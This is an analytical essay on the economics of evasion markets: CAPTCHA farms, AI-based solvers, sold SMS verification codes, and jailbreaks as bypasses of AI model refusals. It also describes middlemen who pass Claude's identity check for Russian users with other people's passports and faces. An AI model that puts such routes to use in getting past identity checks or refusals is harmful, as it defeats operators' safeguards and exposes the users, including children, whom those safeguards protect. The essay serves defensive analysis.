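# The Economics of Markets That Sell Ways Past Online and AI Safeguards

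## How a safeguard creates a market for getting past it

Operators of websites, online platforms and AI models try to block some users and some uses. A webmail provider wants customers but not spammers. The developer of an AI model may want it to explain chemistry but not to help make a poison. A safeguard is any measure that blocks, filters, ranks down or restricts a use its operator does not want. A bypass is one working way past a safeguard, such as an account that has already passed an identity check. Some people make their own bypasses, and others buy them from an evasion service, a business that sells them. The buyers, sellers, suppliers and resellers who deal in bypasses of one kind of safeguard form an evasion market.

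The trade in solved CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, goes back at least to 2006, when someone advertised for a full-time solver and the bids worked out at about one cent per puzzle (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010, *Re: CAPTCHAs*). Solutions were worth nothing until websites began to set these puzzles, so the invention itself "attached value to the problem of solving CAPTCHAs".

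The same thing can now happen within days. Since January 2026 the gaming platform Roblox, which has many young users, has required everyone to pass a facial age scan before using its chat. The Next Web's *Roblox splits its user base into three age-gated tiers* reports that age-verified accounts appeared on eBay for as little as $4 within days of the rule taking effect, and MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* describes a screenshot of an offer at $4.45. There would be no market for passed age scans if Roblox did not require them. Some buyers presumably want to skip a nuisance, but others paying the same price may be adults looking for a way into children's conversations.

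A safeguard creates a market only if someone is willing to pay more to get past it than it costs a seller to get them past it. Both the buyer's willingness to pay and the seller's cost depend on the kind of safeguard.

### Five kinds of safeguard

| Kind | What the operator checks | What a seller supplies | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of humanity | Whether a person or a program is at the other end | A solved puzzle | After one use |
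| Identity check | Who the user is, or the user's age, country or phone number | A verified account, or a person who passes the check for the buyer | When the operator closes the account |
| Content filter | What a message, post or file contains | Content or a sending route that gets through | When the filter changes |
| Ranking rule | How prominently a page should appear | A higher place than the page would otherwise get | When the ranking changes |
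| AI model refusal | What the user is asking the model to do | A jailbreak, an input that gets help the developer set the model up to refuse | When the developer closes the gap |

Unlike other safeguards, ranking rules rarely shut anyone out. A page on the tenth screen of search results is still listed, but hardly anyone will see it, so its owner may pay to have it moved up.

One product can also have several safeguards, each with its own market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Its help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists preventing abuse, enforcing usage policies and complying with the law as the reasons. Someone who buys a verified account gets access to the model, but it will still refuse the same requests as before, and a jailbreak is useless without access. A buyer who has neither an account nor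 a jailbreak therefore needs both, probably from different sellers.

### Who makes a bypass and who sells it

Most people who want a bypass could not make one, or would have to spend far more than they are willing to. The reason is usually fixed cost, the money and effort that go in before the first unit exists. If a seller has a fixed cost of F and a marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) of c, then N units cost F/N + c each. A tool that costs $1,000 to write and nothing to copy costs its maker $1,000 per user if one person uses it and $1 per user if a thousand people do. A specialist with many customers can therefore charge each of them a small fraction of what they would have spent working alone.

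The balance between the two costs varies widely. A jailbreak is text, so once somebody has found it, another copy costs almost nothing. An identity check may need a new person every time, and programming can't spread that cost over many customers. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, an article on a Russian security news site, describes middlemen who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a user in Russia through Claude's identity check. They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, some of them on building sites, to take the check. The migrant worker is the supplier, providing a face and a passport from an eligible country, and the middleman is the seller.

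Wholesalers sell to other businesses, usually in bulk, and retailers sell to the people who will use the product. In 2010 one CAPTCHA service charged its customers $2 per thousand solutions while an affiliated site paid the workers $1, and the difference had to cover servers, commissions and profit. Resellers buy from one service and sell under their own name. Motoyama and colleagues suspected one service of passing its customers' puzzles to a rival that charged a third as much.

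*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this division of labour developed over the history of cybercrime. The hackers of the 1980s built their own tools. Later hackers sold tools, but these were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers run them. Producers then found that they earned more by keeping the tools and selling access and support as a service, and different groups came to specialise in different steps.

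Thomas, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, follow one such chain. A spammer wants to sell replica handbags to Twitter users and needs many fake accounts to post from, which an account merchant supplies. To make the accounts, the merchant pays one party for internet addresses that are not on any blocklist, another for people to solve CAPTCHAs, and a third for mobile phone cards to pass SMS verification, in which a website texts a code to a new user's phone. When someone clicks a link the spammer has posted, other suppliers provide the web address and the hosting. A sales organisation called an affiliate programme takes the order, processes the card payment and arranges delivery from the manufacturer, and the spammer gets a cut of the price.

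A sequence like this, which turns an abusive act into money, is a value chain. Thomas and colleagues divide its participants into profit centres, which bring in money from outside, and support centres, which sell to other participants. In the example, only the handbag sale is a profit centre. Its revenue pays the account merchant, the puzzle solvers and the phone-card supplier, so if handbags stopped selling, this demand for fake Twitter accounts would disappear too. Evasion services are mostly support centres. Relying on one another makes the participants vulnerable in a way that a self-sufficient criminal is not, because a defender who cannot stop the spam may still be able to cut off something it depends on. A choke point is a step in the value chain with few suppliers, which are slow or expensive to replace.

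Thomas and colleagues left open how much people buy rather than make, and their prices are mostly asking prices, which scams and extreme overcharging distort. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) uses sales records instead. It starts from transaction cost economics, the theory of when a business makes something itself and when it buys it. Buying works best when the product is standard and any seller's version will do, because two strangers can then trade once and never meet again. A product tailored to one buyer exposes each side to the other's bad faith, so people tend to make such products themselves or get them from someone they trust.

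The team examined 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. All cybercrime goods, including bypasses, brought in at least $15 million. Over $8 million came from sales to other criminal businesses and nearly $7 million from retail sales, such as a few stolen streaming accounts. The total excludes services that sell through their own websites, as the CAPTCHA solvers did, but it is still modest for six years. Sellers offered something for most steps of the value chain, but often in narrow niches and small volumes, and the team called the supply "spottier" than earlier writers had assumed. Buyers could make up for some lack of technical skill by knowing what to buy, but they could not buy every part of a working scheme.

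Solved CAPTCHAs are highly standardized, so the theory would predict an open market for them. A bypass made for one buyer's unusual purpose is more likely to be sold privately, where researchers will not see it.

### The break-even condition

A buyer profits from a bypass when

v × n × q > p + L

where v is the value of one successful use, n the number of uses before the operator shuts the bypass down, q the share of those uses that succeed, p the price of the bypass, and L the expected loss from being caught (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). The break-even condition is the point at which the two sides are equal.

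The value v need not be money. In 2012, according to Thomas and colleagues, somebody used over 25,000 fake accounts to drown out discussion of alleged fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections. Whoever paid for that campaign was not trying to make sales. The condition still holds in such cases, but the left-hand side is much harder for an outsider to estimate.

Webmail spam is easier to work through, and Motoyama and colleagues supply the figures. A spammer must solve a CAPTCHA to open an account, which at $1 per thousand costs $0.001. Each message sent from the account earns about $0.00001 on average, an estimate they took from earlier research on pharmaceutical spam. Leave out the risk of being caught, and set q at 1 because the estimate is already an average over all messages sent, including those that nobody read. The account then pays for itself after

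$0.001 ÷ $0.00001 = 100 messages.

Now suppose the provider adds a new filter that stops nine messages in ten. The share q falls to 0.1, each message sent earns a tenth as much, and the spammer needs 1,000 messages to break even. The filter doesn't change the CAPTCHA or its price, but it gives the provider ten times as many messages in which to notice the account and close it before the spammer breaks even. If the provider closes accounts after 500 messages, the spammer makes $0.004 per account without the filter and loses $0.0005 per account with it.

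These figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of spam. Motoyama and colleagues warn that the revenue estimate comes from a single study of spam sent straight from hijacked computers, which reaches fewer inboxes than spam from webmail accounts. Delivery through webmail could cost over 100 times as much at retail, which suggests that buyers valued it more. If a message were worth 100 times the estimate, the first one sent would cover the cost of the CAPTCHA. The cost of an account is also uncertain, because opening one takes more than solving a CAPTCHA. Thomas and colleagues list ready-made Hotmail accounts at $4 to $30 per thousand, and at those prices the original estimate gives a break-even point of 400 to 3,000 messages per account.

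A calculation can instead account for failures in the price. Suppose a CAPTCHA service charges $2 per thousand answers, and 70% of them are both correct and fast enough to use. A thousand usable answers then cost $2 ÷ 0.70, or $2.86. When L is zero, raising the price this way has the same effect as lowering q, but the calculation should count each failure only once.

The condition can also be rearranged to give the most a buyer would pay, v × n × q − L. The least a seller can accept over time is the cost of supply, so no market forms if the buyer's limit is below that cost. If the limit is higher, competition between sellers tends to push the price down towards cost, and a buyer with a very valuable use may pay far less than the bypass is worth to them. The $4 price of a Roblox account is some evidence of how cheaply a seller could obtain one, but very little evidence of the harm a buyer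 could do with it.

### Making abuse impossible and making it unprofitable

Some safeguards leave no way past them to sell. A platform whose chat doesn't allow pictures, for example, has no picture filter to evade. But safeguards this certain usually take the function away from everyone, and most operators want to keep their legitimate users. They use friction instead, which is cost, delay or effort that a safeguard adds without making abuse impossible.

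CAPTCHAs are the standard case. In 2010 a determined buyer could have a million of them solved for $1,000, so they plainly did not stop automated access. Motoyama and colleagues argue that they should be judged instead by their effect on abusers' profits. A CAPTCHA slightly reduces the profit from every abusive account, so schemes that earn less per account than the cost of solving it drop out and only the more efficient ones remain. Thomas and colleagues call technical protections against bulk account creation in general "in truth financial barriers". On this view an operator can change any term of the break-even condition: raise p with a costlier check, cut n by closing accounts sooner, lower q with a filter, or raise L by pursuing offenders.

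Each of these also has drawbacks for the operator. Stricter checks tend to produce more false positives, which are legitimate users or uses that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Roblox sorts users into age brackets, some only two or three years wide, with a scan whose average error for under-18s was 1.4 years in certified testing, so it will place some children in the wrong bracket. Motoyama and colleagues conclude from this trade-off that the operator should rely on the cheap, mild safeguard up to the point where an abuser would break even, and add the expensive one only at that point. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, when it asked for a phone check only after a user had passed a CAPTCHA and shown suspicious behaviour, such as opening several accounts from one internet address.

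There is some evidence that imperfect safeguards slow abuse of AI models too. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found signs that model refusals and saturated criminal markets were together keeping new AI-enabled harms from becoming widespread. Their evidence concerns for-profit crime, mostly done in bulk, which friction should be best at slowing.

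Spam is an example of volume abuse, misuse that is profitable only when repeated many times, so even a tiny cost per attempt can remove the profit. In one-off misuse, a single success is enough, so a bypass that costs a few dollars, or a few hundred, may be no obstacle.

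## CAPTCHA solving: how labour and software set the price

People have been selling solved CAPTCHAs for about twenty years, and researchers have bought from these sellers, worked for them and recorded their prices. A seller can pay people to solve the puzzles or use software, and the cheaper method limits what any seller can charge. Paying people was the cheaper method for most of the market's history.

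### From the customer's software to a worker and back

In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues traced how one CAPTCHA was solved. A customer was running a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk. When Google displayed a CAPTCHA, the program sent the image to a retailer, which charged $2 per thousand answers, or a fifth of a cent each. The retailer queued the image on an affiliated site for workers, where a worker earning $1 per thousand typed the letters. The retailer then returned the answer to the program, which entered it and finished opening the account.

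To test the services, the team bought from eight of them between September 2009 and February 2010. They sent a puzzle to each service every five minutes for up to 133 days, using CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites and from reCaptcha, which supplied many other sites. List prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At seven services, 86–89% of the answers were correct, and at the eighth, about 80% were. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20 seconds, soon enough for most websites. Two services, charging $5 and $6.60, closed during the study, probably because cheaper rivals had taken their customers.

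Although accuracy was similar across services, some customers paid twenty times as much as others, in some cases for speed. The $20 service had the lowest median time, 9.4 seconds, and was better value than one with a list price of $2 for customers who needed answers within eight seconds. Other customers probably paid more because their software gave them no choice. Some developers of account-opening and spamming programs tied their products to one expensive solving service and took a share of its earnings. An outside developer then wrote a plug-in that connected one of these programs to a cheaper service, which cut the cost of solving by more than 90%.

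Wages had been falling steeply, and retail prices had fallen with them. In 2007, advertisements for solvers offered as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009. In 2010, $0.75 was common, and some workers earned only $0.50. The job takes no skill and requires only an internet connection, so employers shifted their hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. On one site, average monthly earnings among the hundred best-paid workers fell from $106 at the start of December 2009 to $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses.

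One owner told the team anonymously that profit was routinely half of his revenue, with about a tenth going to servers and bandwidth and the remaining 40% to wages and commissions for software developers. The team could not check his accounts, but his claims about speed and accuracy matched their tests. A service that charged $2 and paid its workers $1 could not have made that margin at list prices. But some services let customers bid above the list price for priority at busy times, and the team saw no sign that workers' pay rose with the bids, so the extra money probably went to the owner.

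New kinds of puzzle could also make solving more profitable for retailers. In December 2009 Microsoft began using one on its Club Bing site that required people to pick out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later a retailer was selling solutions for $4 per thousand, double its usual price, apparently without paying its workers double. The workers solved 46.5% of the puzzles the team sent and took a median of 39 seconds, which was less reliable and slower than before Microsoft's change.

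### Why workers beat software in 2010

Solving software has no wage bill and can run at any hour, but it needs updating when puzzles change. A forum-spamming program on sale since 2006, which cost $540 in 2010, included its own solvers. Motoyama and colleagues found that all but one of them took a second or less per puzzle and made no mistakes. However, these solvers worked only on weak puzzles, and forums responded to the spam by changing their puzzles. In August 2009 the developer added connections to human solving services, presumably because keeping the solvers up to date had become too much work.

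Software was less accurate on stronger puzzles. A program written to solve reCaptcha's images got 30% right on a version from early 2008 and 18% on one from late 2009, while people got 75–90% right. News of the program came out in December 2009. reCaptcha had changed its images again by late January 2010, and nobody had updated the program by the time the study was published.

The team worked out what such a program would have to do to pay for itself. Suppose a solving service spends $10,000 on software that gets 30% of answers right and costs nothing to run. Workers would do the same job for $0.50 per thousand, or $0.0005 each. The software becomes the cheaper choice after

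$10,000 ÷ $0.0005 = 20 million correct answers,

which at 30% accuracy takes more than 65 million attempts. The team put the capacity of the whole industry at around a million puzzles a day, so 20 million answers would be about three weeks of everyone's work, all on one type of puzzle. The number is so large because wages were so low. At the $10 per thousand that some workers earned in 2007, the software would have paid for itself after one million correct answers.

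Wrong answers also shortened the time that solving software remained useful. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers, and a site's operator could tell that someone was using software when wrong answers suddenly rose across the whole site. The owner who spoke to the team had tried automated solving, found that each new program stopped working too soon, and called it "a big waste of time."

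Motoyama and colleagues had a more general explanation for this. Attackers usually have an easier job than defenders, because producing new versions of something is usually much easier than recognising them. A spammer, for example, only has to write a new message, while the filter has to recognise it as spam. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website produces the puzzles and the attacker's software has to recognise them. A site that keeps changing its puzzles should therefore stay ahead, and the team concluded that "the conscientious defender has largely won the war" against software.

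Stefan Savage, a member of the team, made the same argument two years later in the comments on an article at the news site Krebs on Security (2012). He wrote that a site can change its CAPTCHA cheaply, and that when it does, whoever paid for the solver loses their investment.

CAPTCHA farms are businesses that employ people to solve the puzzles. A redesign that ruined a $10,000 program often made little difference to them, because a person who could read the old letters could usually read the new ones too.

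### Farms after 2010

The steep fall in prices did not continue. In 2021 Dan Woods of the security company F5 signed up with one farm as both a customer and a worker, and earned seven-tenths of a cent after solving 23 puzzles. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the prices of five services, four of which advertised that people did all the work. The table gives prices and wages for human solving only.

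| Year | Customer pays per thousand | Worker earns per thousand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1–20 | $0.50–1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012 | $0.70–1 | $0.35–1 | Krebs on Security |
| 2021 | $0.75 for distorted letters, $2.99 for Google's newer puzzles | $0.30 and $1.01 | F5 |
| 2023 | $0.60–1.39 for distorted letters, $0.95–3.99 for other types | $0.26 for letters and $1 for images, at one service | Jin and colleagues |

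Solving distorted letters became a little cheaper, while newer puzzles cost more because they take longer. The workers' share of the retail price seems to have shrunk, from half in the 2010 example to 40% for letters and 34% for Google's puzzles at the farm Woods joined. Someone solving letters there for eleven hours without a break would have made about $1.20.

From 2013, Google and other suppliers replaced distorted letters with behavioural CAPTCHAs, which also examine how a visitor uses the page, such as how they move the mouse, and may not show a puzzle. If the visitor seems human, the supplier issues a token, a short-lived code that the website then checks. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, cites a survey in which 88% of the CAPTCHAs on leading websites were behavioural.

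The farms adapted to behavioural checks by selling tokens instead of typed answers, and by helping the worker and the customer, who are different people on different computers, look like a single visitor. They were charging about $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs when Nguyen and colleagues wrote, and the team concluded that the economics had barely changed since 2010.

For 92 days between March and August 2023, the same team ran software that posed as workers on two farms. The software recorded the website each request targeted, then spoiled the request so that it never solved a puzzle for a customer. It logged 425,257 requests for 1,417 websites. About 60% of the requests were for Twitter, where most of the customers were apparently trying to open accounts. Other customers wanted Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil, driving tests in Britain or payouts from class-action settlements in the United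 States. These figures measure demand, since the team could not tell how many of the requests another worker later solved.

*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) still gives a price of $1 to $4 and attributes the farms' survival to the token, which someone other than the visitor who earned it can use. It proposes binding each token to the browser or device that obtained it, so that a worker could not simply hand it over.

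With device attestation, the visitor's phone or computer sends the website a signed statement that it is genuine hardware running unaltered software, and the website may then skip the puzzle. A worker who solves image puzzles can't produce this statement, so a seller would need real devices. But the statement doesn't show that a person is using the device, so a seller with a room full of genuine phones could still pass. The price of a bypass would then depend on what the phones cost and how many times the website accepted each one. The check could also shut out people with old or unusual devices.

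### What AI changed

The fifth service that Jin and colleagues tested advertised that AI did all its solving. It was the cheapest of the five for every type of puzzle, and in a one-day test it passed more than 80% of the time on most types. Nobody outside the company saw how it worked, but its answers came back faster and at more regular intervals than its rivals', as one would expect from software. It failed every puzzle of one type, which tests spatial reasoning, and so did two of the services that advertised human workers.

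By 2023, software could undercut human solvers by a wide margin on some puzzles but only roughly match them on others. For hCaptcha's puzzles, the software service charged $0.60 per thousand, while the human services charged $1.79 to $2.99. Even if a fifth of the software's answers failed, a thousand correct ones would cost $0.75. For Google's image puzzles, it charged $0.80 per thousand, or $1.00 after the same adjustment, and the cheapest human offer started at $0.95.

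A CAPTCHA supplier could still defeat a solver trained for one type of puzzle by switching to another type. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by using a general-purpose vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. They reported that their system solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles (60.7%) across 26 types, none of which it had been trained on.

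That system was too expensive to compete with the farms. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, put its cost at $2.40 per hundred solutions, or $24 per thousand, which is six to 24 times what a farm charges. Other AI agents cost more. One tested for *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) cost $66.40 to run once through the benchmark's 225 puzzles, or about 30 cents per puzzle.

In 2010, a software solver cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to run, so it needed high volume to recover the expense. A general-purpose model needs little or no development for a new puzzle, but each use costs money. At $24 per thousand, it is more expensive than a worker at any volume, and only a lower running cost would change that.

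Combining the two kinds of model avoids both problems. Salman and Bicakci paired a small, fast image recogniser with a slower general-purpose model that anyone can download. The fast one handles familiar images. The slower one handles the rest, and its answers are used to train the fast one. When the researchers, acting as the website, altered the images to confuse the fast recogniser, its accuracy fell from 83% to zero, while the general-purpose model still got 75% right. Retraining on the slower model's answers brought the fast one back to 65% without human help. In a simulated year of monthly alterations, the system recovered every time.

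The whole system identified 85.4% of test images correctly, but a single puzzle can contain nine or more images, so its pass rate on real websites could be quite different. The year of attack and defence was also a simulation, in which the website altered its images but never introduced a new kind of puzzle. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that small models can solve CAPTCHAs. A small model trained specially for the task had a pass rate 9.4% higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, on puzzles weighted by how often people would meet them online.

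| Way of solving | Cost before the first answer | Cost of each further answer | When the site changes its puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | Little | Under $1 to about $1 per thousand in recent wages | Workers learn the new type |
| Specialised software in 2010 | About $10,000 in the example | Almost nothing | A programmer starts again |
| General-purpose AI model | Little | $24 per thousand in one system | Often still works |
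| Small model trained by a larger one | Set-up and computing | Very little | Retrains itself, at least in simulation |

Automatic retraining reduces the $10,000 in the 2010 calculation. If adapting to a changed puzzle took $100 of computing, to use an illustrative figure, software would cost less than workers at $0.50 per thousand after 200,000 correct answers instead of 20 million. A busy service could reach that number long before the site changed its puzzle again.

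Websites can still find puzzles that AI models solve poorly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven leading models on 18 types of CAPTCHA. The models reliably solved those that mainly required recognising something, at a cost and speed the team called "human-like". They did much worse when they had to point to an exact spot, click things in order or count objects in a cluttered picture. When the team redesigned one of the easy types to require precise pointing and counting, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

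Those models are now about a year old. Better software around a model can also help. In *CaptchaAgent* (2026), it raised first-try success by 21 to 26 percentage points over a standard agent using the same 2025 models, although the best result was only 46.8%. Newer models can get stuck too. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a Claude model that Anthropic restricts access to because it is so capable. Asked to find the shape that didn't match the others, the model went over the same images until the puzzle expired. The incident comes from an Anthropic security report, which Capelouto (2026) also covered in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. Although it is a single case, it suggests that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular puzzle.

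*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) records a forum member's claim that a general-purpose AI model had replaced a paid solving service for opening accounts in bulk. The claim is anonymous and covers only one kind of puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that commercial farms have begun combining AI with human labour, which makes sense if software is cheaper for easy puzzles and people are still needed for the rest. In that case, wages would still set the price of solving hard puzzles, while computing costs would set the price of solving easy ones.

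Several conclusions from 2010 no longer hold. Motoyama and colleagues wrote that no completely general way of solving CAPTCHAs had emerged, and that automated solving was not viable as a business. General-purpose models now solve many types without preparation, and by 2023 a service that was almost certainly automated was undercutting the farms. The claim that the defender has the easier job is now weaker. A website can still change its puzzle cheaply, but an attacker's software may now cope with the change or adapt to it at little cost. The website also needs a puzzle that people solve easily and current models solve badly, and such puzzles are becoming rarer.

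### What the puzzles cost legitimate users

Searles and Tsudik's *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"* reports a study in which 1,000 paid participants each solved ten types of CAPTCHA. Average times ranged from about 3 seconds for ticking a box to 43 seconds for a game-like puzzle. Participants who solved the CAPTCHAs while opening an account took 27% longer on average than those asked only to solve them, which suggests that laboratory tests understate how long CAPTCHAs take.

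They also compared their participants with bots described in earlier research. The people were right 50–85% of the time, depending on the puzzle, and the bots 85–100%. The two groups did not take the same tests under the same conditions, so the exact gap means little. But a test that people fail more often than bots wrongly rejects people without keeping many bots out.

A legitimate user who values their time at $15 an hour loses about 6 cents' worth of it on a 15-second puzzle. An abuser who buys the answer from a farm pays between 0.1 and 0.4 cents, so the legitimate user loses roughly 15 to 60 times as much per puzzle.

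In a second study, 174 of the 574 people who started, or 30%, quit before the end. Those who were opening an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who were only solving puzzles, and doubling the pay halved the number who quit in the account-opening group. Participants were solving a series of CAPTCHAs for a small payment, so a shop should not expect to lose 30% of its customers over one puzzle. But some of those who quit gave up money by leaving, and ordinary website visitors aren't paid to stay.

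Defenders of CAPTCHAs usually argue that users would face something worse without them. Savage wrote in comments on Krebs on Security that because a CAPTCHA drives out the least profitable schemes, the site operator can reserve more expensive checks, such as phone checks, for "a far smaller number of cases". The anonymous owner of a solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had thousands of customers but that five to ten of them produced 75% of his traffic. This is consistent with only large, efficient operations finding solving worthwhile, although many ordinary businesses also depend on a few big customers.

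The burden is also lighter than the longest solving times suggest, because many visitors never see a hard puzzle. Google's system showed 71–85% of Searles and Tsudik's participants only a box to tick, which took a median of 3.7 seconds. hCaptcha, which sells CAPTCHAs and so has an interest in showing that they work, says that in 2026 they regularly cut the total volume of attacks by 70–90%. Some attackers may have moved to other websites, which would still benefit the customer who paid for the CAPTCHA.

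How well a CAPTCHA deters abuse depends on the price of solving it. At $1 per thousand, it deters only schemes that earn less than a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA solved. If AI cuts the price to $0.10, that threshold will fall to a hundredth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues recognised in 2010 that as solving gets cheaper, operators must use their other checks more aggressively to keep fraud at the same level. More legitimate users will then face both the CAPTCHA and the more burdensome checks it was supposed to spare them.

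## Fake accounts: phone checks and the cost of a scarce input

When solving a CAPTCHA costs too little to keep abusers out, many operators add SMS verification, which requires the user to enter a code texted to their phone. A CAPTCHA-solving farm can produce more answers by hiring more people, but phone numbers come from carriers, which usually charge for them. The platform can also count how many accounts have used a number and refuse it next time.

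The code shows only that the person opening the account could get a text sent to that number at that moment. The phone may belong to someone else, and the user may lose access to it an hour later. A business that controls many numbers can therefore sell the codes. The buyer chooses a platform and a country, and the seller supplies a number and passes on the code when it arrives.

Many sellers run SIM farms, which are collections of SIM cards, sometimes thousands of them, that fraudsters also use to send scam texts in bulk (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*). Other sellers use virtual numbers, which need no SIM card of their own. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* reports that at least one seller got its codes from thousands of infected Android phones, presumably without their owners' knowledge. Some websites offer disposable numbers for free, and *Your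 Code is 0000* (2023) found that people mostly use these numbers to get round phone checks. It also found that messages for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year, when researchers last counted in 2018, to millions.

### What a code costs

The broadest record of prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is based on it. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. Software then collects the price and stock that sellers list for each combination of country and platform. The index covers more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI, and its averages give more weight to combinations with more codes in stock. Four sellers supply the prices at any one time, according to the University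 of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The table gives averages for the study year, from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

| Country of the number | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
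| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The price for a particular country and platform can be far from the average for either. The Jerusalem Post reported in December 2025 that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggested that messaging apps might vet new users more strictly.

The index uses asking prices and weights them by stock rather than sales, so a seller with a large stock of codes that nobody wants would pull the average down. It also leaves out governments that run their own equipment and sellers who show their prices only to registered customers.

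Even a 10-cent code costs 100 times as much as a CAPTCHA solved at $1 per thousand. A spammer earning $0.00001 per message, the earlier estimate for webmail, would have to send 10,000 messages to recover the cost of one code. But the price deters a political campaign much less, because it needs fewer accounts and isn't trying to profit from each one. Researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X that used generative AI to hold conversations. At the average price of 10 cents, codes for all of them would have cost $114.

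### Virtual numbers and physical SIMs

The Cambridge team also bought codes to see whether they worked. Codes for US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If a seller charges 10 cents per attempt, including failed attempts, a working code costs on average 48 cents at a 21% success rate and 11 cents at 90%.

The team attributed much of this difference to the kind of number. Companies that provide phone services to other businesses sell cheap virtual numbers by the thousand. But these numbers often carry data identifying the company that issued them, and many platforms block them. A SIM card from an ordinary carrier is harder to block because it looks like any other customer's. It is also more expensive to supply, since the seller has to buy the card and run the hardware that holds it. After a failed attempt, some platforms ban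 the internet address it came from, so a buyer may save money overall by paying more for a physical SIM.

### Sharing one number among many accounts

A seller can spread the cost of a SIM card over many sales. Anton Dek, the study's other co-lead, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from codes for the apps in highest demand, then profit from all the others. At the average prices in the table, one WhatsApp code and one Telegram code together bring in $1.91. If the card costs less than that, every later sale is almost entirely profit, even at 8 cents.

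Sharing can also happen within one platform, if it accepts the same number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how far this undermines a phone check. Let K be the cost of a number, m the number of accounts it can verify, and c the other costs of opening each account. An operator might assume that every fake account costs K + c, but a seller who uses each number fully pays only

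K/m + c.

Suppose a phone number costs 30 cents, the other costs come to 2 cents per account, and the platform allows five accounts per number. If the operator counts a full number for each account, it estimates a cost of 32 cents per account, but the seller's actual cost is 8 cents. Maleki and colleagues used published prices for phone verification and found that such estimates overstated the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

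The formula also shows why making numbers more expensive is a poor way to deter sellers. If the price of a number doubled to 60 cents, an honest user with one account would pay 30 cents more, while the seller would pay only 6 cents more per account. If the platform instead allowed one account per number, the seller's cost per account would rise from 8 cents to 32, and the honest user would pay nothing extra. Maleki and colleagues favour such caps for this reason. However, a strict cap would shut out family members who share a phone, and perhaps anyone whose number had belonged to someone else. It also wouldn't stop the seller from using the same SIM on other platforms.

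### Why prices differ between countries

A code for a Japanese number costs 49 times as much as one for a British number. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Because the two factors occur together in both countries, comparing them with cheaper countries cannot show how much each contributes.

ID rules alone don't make codes expensive. Russia and Indonesia also require identification to register a SIM card, yet The Jerusalem Post lists both among the cheapest countries for codes, at 10 cents or less each. A rule may add little to the price if shops ignore it or if one person can register many cards.

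The price of SIM cards can't easily account for the whole gap either. Japanese codes cost $4.83 more than British ones, so if a seller got 20 sales from each card, a Japanese card would have to cost about $97 more than a British one to explain the difference. It seems more likely that Japanese numbers are hard to get in bulk, bring in fewer sales each, or come from only a few competing sellers. Strict rules could contribute to all of these, so the team may be right that regulation matters. But comparing countries at one point in time is weak evidence, and comparing prices in one country before and after a change of law would be a better test.

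Local numbers matter more for Telegram and WhatsApp than for Facebook and Instagram. The Cambridge team examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. In the countries about to vote, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign that wants to look local needs local numbers. A Facebook account can post about an election in another country without most readers noticing where it was registered.

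The team takes the price rises before elections as a sign of demand from influence operations. That is plausible, but the index doesn't record who is buying, and ordinary marketing may also increase before an election. The rises are also small, about 11 cents for an average Telegram code and 15 cents for a WhatsApp code, so sellers apparently met most of the extra demand.

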